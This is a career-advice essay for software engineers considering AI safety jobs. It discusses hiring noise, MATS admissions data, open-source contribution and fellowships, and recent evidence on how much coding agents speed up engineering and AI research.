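Employers can report a shortage and reject capable applicants without being confused or dishonest, because screening is imperfect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people apply for a post and 50 of them would do it very well. Fairly good screening might pass 40 of those 50 but also 45 of the other 450, so more than half of the 85 remaining candidates would be the wrong choice. A big company could hire one of them, supervise them closely and move them if things went badly. A team with no spare senior staff may prefer to leave the post empty, as some employers in the interview study of 18 professionals apparently do. Whether or not it hires anyone, the employer rejects at least 49 people who would have done the job very well.

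If AI is advancing as fast as these organizations believe, leaving an engineering post empty for six months is also a serious loss, and some of their caution in hiring may be a mistake. Individual applicants can't change that, but they can treat a single rejection as weak evidence of their ability. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* notes that even one of the five best candidates for a post is more likely to be rejected than to get an offer, and that an employer usually has only a CV and three to ten hours of interviews to judge by.

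In three MATS cohorts, a timed coding test predicted fairly well who would get in but had almost no relationship with how highly mentors rated the fellows' work, according to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, most of whom had presumably done well on the test, so the result doesn't mean that coding ability is irrelevant. It suggests that an engineer who already codes well will gain little by practising for a slightly higher score. All the information in an application together explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort, and MATS (2026) calls selection from applications "fundamentally noisy".

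Employers give a lot of weight to the opinion of somebody they trust. The hiring managers who spoke to MATS in 2025 considered the best evidence about a candidate to be having worked with them directly, or hearing from a respected colleague who had. They trusted this more than credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS has an interest in saying so, because its fellowship gives people such a reference, but its admissions figures are consistent with the claim. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in summer 2026, 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization were on at least one mentor's list for an offer or the waiting list, compared with 7.2% of those without one. The figure was 4.4% for applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI.

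Some of that gap must come from experience, since a person who has a referee at Redwood has usually done some safety work already. Among applicants who reached the final stage, references only modestly improved MATS's predictions. But a software engineer whose referees are two managers at a bank starts at a disadvantage, however enthusiastic they are.

### Which engineers have the best chances

In their postings and interviews, AI safety organizations favour engineers who have several years' experience in large production codebases and can work without much supervision. Security specialists and engineers who have done some research are in an especially good position. Recent graduates, front-end developers and people unknown in the field have a harder time.

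How much research matters depends on the type of safety work. When MATS analysed which scores predicted a place on a mentor's list in 2026, research skills came first, mathematics second and software engineering third. Machine learning engineering had no weight in MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, but these applicants had already passed a filter that scored them on machine learning, which had removed most of the weakest. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* examined three research areas separately, and machine learning engineering had a small positive weight in each.

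Software engineering was the strongest predictor for mentors working on AI control and oversight, who study how to supervise models and limit the harm from untrustworthy ones. It hardly mattered to interpretability mentors, who favoured mathematics and research skills. An engineer who sends the same résumé to both groups will probably do poorly with one of them.

For an engineer with the right skills but no connections, contributing to the field's open-source software is probably the best place to start. BlueDot suggests fixing reported problems in Inspect, ControlArena (which tests methods of controlling AI models) or TransformerLens (a library for looking inside them), or adding a published test to Inspect's public collection. This work needs little machine learning, and BlueDot tells engineers not to force themselves through hundreds of hours of study if machine learning isn't their strength.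 Contributing also gives engineers practice in finding their way around a large shared codebase, which employers in MATS's 2025 interviews said candidates often couldn't do. Maintainers who review a contributor's pull requests over several months may also be able to write a reference.

Engineers who want to do research need to show more than this. They can repeat a published safety experiment on a different model, or change one variable, and post the results. The leaders in 80,000 Hours' survey strongly recommended doing work in public, because it lets employers see that a person can do the job. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* collected rejection letters from 20 organizations, and publishing was also among the most common advice in them. The surveyed leaders mentioned BlueDot's courses more often than any other way to prepare. Several thought a course or fellowship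 gave talented people enough background in AI to be hired, except in technical research jobs.

A fellowship gives an engineer the most convincing reference, from a mentor who has watched them work for about three months. Even that may be too short, because some employers told MATS that they couldn't distinguish fellows who could work independently from those who did well only under close supervision. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, though it had chosen them partly because they were likely to.

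Applying also takes a lot of time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is a first-hand account by an applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS alone, including a three-hour work test, and received no offer. Five applications of that length would take 110 hours, though some answers could be reused, and an engineer could spend that time fixing bugs in Inspect instead. Jen advises people to continue their ordinary job search and add a few AI safety applications to it, which is sensible for an engineer who has a mortgage and can't count on an answer within eight months.

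## How much engineering AI systems now do

Hilton's advice to learn the trade in an ordinary engineering job assumes that the skills will keep their value as career capital. That assumption looked safe in 2022, when 80,000 Hours listed good job security as an advantage of software engineering. It cited a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that the number of software jobs in the country would grow by 22% between 2020 and 2030, compared with 8% for all occupations. Coding agents now do some of the work that engineers in those jobs would have done.

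### Software jobs since 2022

The Bureau projects that software development jobs will grow 15% from 2024 to 2034, which is lower than its previous projection but still about five times the 3% it expects for all occupations. It projects a 6% fall for computer programmers, a smaller group who mostly write code to other people's designs. The Bureau relies heavily on past trends, so its projections are slow to reflect a technology that changes within months. They also combine jobs at all experience levels, so the total can grow even if beginners are struggling to find work.

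*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks employment using records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up.

Payroll records don't show why employment fell. Besides AI, possible causes include the rise in interest rates in 2022, overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, and a tax change that made software development more expensive. To separate AI's effect from causes like these, the economists compared occupations within the same firm. Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to the least exposed. The pattern remained when the economists excluded technology firms, so a general slump in technology is unlikely to explain all of it.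 But the decline for young developers began around the time ChatGPT came out, well before AI could do much programming alone, so something else probably caused the early part of it.

### From slower to faster

METR ran the best-known experiment on AI and programming in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

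Random assignment makes this good evidence about those developers and the tools of that time, but the tools are now far out of date. The study is also a reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much AI speeds them up, including hiring managers' impressions.

In February 2026, METR published an update based on a larger trial that began in the second half of 2025. Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought these estimates of time saved were probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were presumably the tasks where AI helped most.

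A trial can avoid this problem by giving everyone AI. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) gave participants eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot covers a single task and can't show how either group would have done without AI. Still, the task was to make an experiment cheaper to run, which is the kind of work Hilton thought would keep engineers valuable.

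### What AI companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers far more work, but its comparison is less controlled. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

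The agents improved over those seven months, but the researchers also changed which tasks they handed over. People who learn what an agent does badly stop giving it those tasks, so its success rate goes up even if the agent stays the same. The figures also leave out work that nobody thought worth delegating.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved complex inference code. Goodfire's engineers did work similar to the second kind when they modified SGLang to record a model's activations. Agents are more likely to take over the work of an engineer who mostly watches dashboards and restarts failed jobs.

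According to the news site Decrypt, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind in October 2026 still needed a human to steer or contribute. That could mean anything from writing one sentence of instruction to writing half the code, so the figure doesn't measure how much work was left for people. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements suited the company, because the first is reassuring in a safety report and the second sounds impressive in an interview.

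Outside researchers have examined Anthropic most closely. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The 1.9 estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning.

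None of these measurements covers a safety team. Some evidence suggests that automation may reach safety teams more slowly. OpenAI found in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

### The cost of checking

An agent with a 46% success rate can save an engineer less than 46% of their time, because the engineer has to find out which attempts succeeded. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. The engineer spends 5 hours checking and about 16 hours redoing the failures, so the work takes about 21 hours instead of 30. If the agent succeeds only 25% of the time, the work takes 27.5 hours. At that rate, the engineer saves nothing if each check takes 45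 minutes.

Handing a task to an AI agent generally saves time only if checking the result takes less than the success rate multiplied by the time the task would take by hand. This assumes that the check catches every failure and that giving the instructions takes no time. For a three-hour task, the limit is about 83 minutes at a 46% success rate and 45 minutes at 25%. So on difficult systems code, an engineer who can spot a bad design in fifteen minutes saves time by using an agent, while one who needs an hour would do better to write the code by hand.

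This may be partly why the employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 found senior engineers far more effective with coding agents than juniors. Senior engineers noticed when the AI's code was badly designed and told it what to fix. Juniors often accepted the code uncritically, which looks faster for a while, and built "spaghetti code" that somebody later had to rewrite.

Researchers who studied more than 700 software firms found that AI coding agents greatly increased the amount of code developers produced but not the amount of software the firms shipped, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). Requests for code review nearly doubled and reviews took 49% longer, which cancelled out the time saved in writing code, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* on the French site Developpez.com. Safety researchers don't ship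 much software and can throw away the code for a quick experiment without anyone reviewing it for long-term use, but a mistake in that code can still produce a false result about whether a model is dangerous.

### Two views of which skill becomes scarce

Some people conclude that AI agents' ability to write code favours researchers, while others conclude the opposite. The argument for researchers starts from what an experiment needs, which is an idea, some code, computing time and somebody to interpret the result. If agents write the code, a team can try many more ideas, but its computing time is still limited, so the people who add most are those with the research taste to pick the right experiments.

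Most of the technical organizations MATS interviewed thought that connectors, who create new research agendas, would become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. MATS added in a comment that AI companies still want iterators, and now look for ones with "extreme research taste", but admit that AI will largely replace iterators' skills within a few years.

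*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, notes that in OpenAI's data the amount of code changed per contributor had risen about eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This is some evidence that writing code no longer holds researchers back, but a shortage of computing power or a lot of useless code would produce the same pattern.

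The assumption that research taste will stay human is weak. OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas they were asked about from GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out only months later. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last. An engineer who spends five years on a PhD to escape automation may find that AI has automated research too by the time they graduate.

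The rival conclusion is that AI agents increase the need for experienced engineers. Agents produce more code than anyone can read closely, and some of it is wrong or insecure. The more of this code a team runs, the more it needs people who can divide a system into parts that can fail safely, design tests that catch errors, and decide which machines and passwords an agent may use. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer had little code left to write but still needed to understand the pipeline well enough to reject a bad repair.

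This view fits the review delays at those 700 firms, OpenAI's low success rate on inference code, and Shah's account of how much checking a change to Gemini needs.

But AI can learn to check code too, and if agents get better at testing their own, the backlog of reviews could shrink as quickly as it grew. Even if it doesn't, one good engineer can supervise several agents. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that teams could want fewer engineers even as an engineer's judgment becomes more valuable.

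The two views are compatible, and which one applies more probably depends on the employer. A small nonprofit that runs short experiments on open models has little infrastructure to protect and may gain most from somebody with good ideas. AISI would take a serious risk if it ran its escape tests without anyone who understood the underlying systems. Security and distributed-systems engineers have the best prospects under the second view, and research engineers who design their own experiments do fairly well under both. Somebody whose main skill is turning a clear specification into working code has limited prospects under either.

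### Starting with years in industry

Unfortunately, that is how most engineers begin. In the career that 80,000 Hours described in 2022, a junior engineer spends about three years on small, clearly specified tasks with a lot of guidance, and becomes a senior engineer after five to eight years. Someone who starts at the end of 2026 would reach that level between 2031 and 2034. The organizations MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical execution roles to fall within two to five years, which means by the end of 2030 at the latest. (They could be wrong, and MATS hadn't formally assessed how well its 2024 report had held up.)

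An engineer with five or more years of experience with large systems has little reason to wait before applying to AI safety organizations. They already have the judgment that employers now want, and another two years in industry would add less to it than the first five did, while AI agents keep improving.

For an engineer two or three years into their career, the value of a job depends on what it teaches. Designing systems, reviewing other people's code and working out why a service failed are good practice for supervising agents. Closing routine tickets is not good practice, especially if an agent writes the fixes and nobody asks the engineer to explain them. 80,000 Hours warned in 2022 that repeating one year of experience five times is not the same as gaining five years of experience, and agents make that mistake easier to make.

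New graduates have the hardest choice, because safety organizations mostly want experienced people and the jobs that would give them experience are getting scarcer. An ordinary job is still a reasonable start if they can get one, preferably at a startup or on a small team where they will make design decisions early. They can also apply to safety organizations every year instead of waiting until they are senior.

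If companies stop training junior engineers, experienced engineers could be rare in the 2030s, and the juniors who still managed to enter the field would be in demand. This would happen only if AI agents still can't do a senior engineer's job by then, and their success on four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI nearly tripled in seven months.
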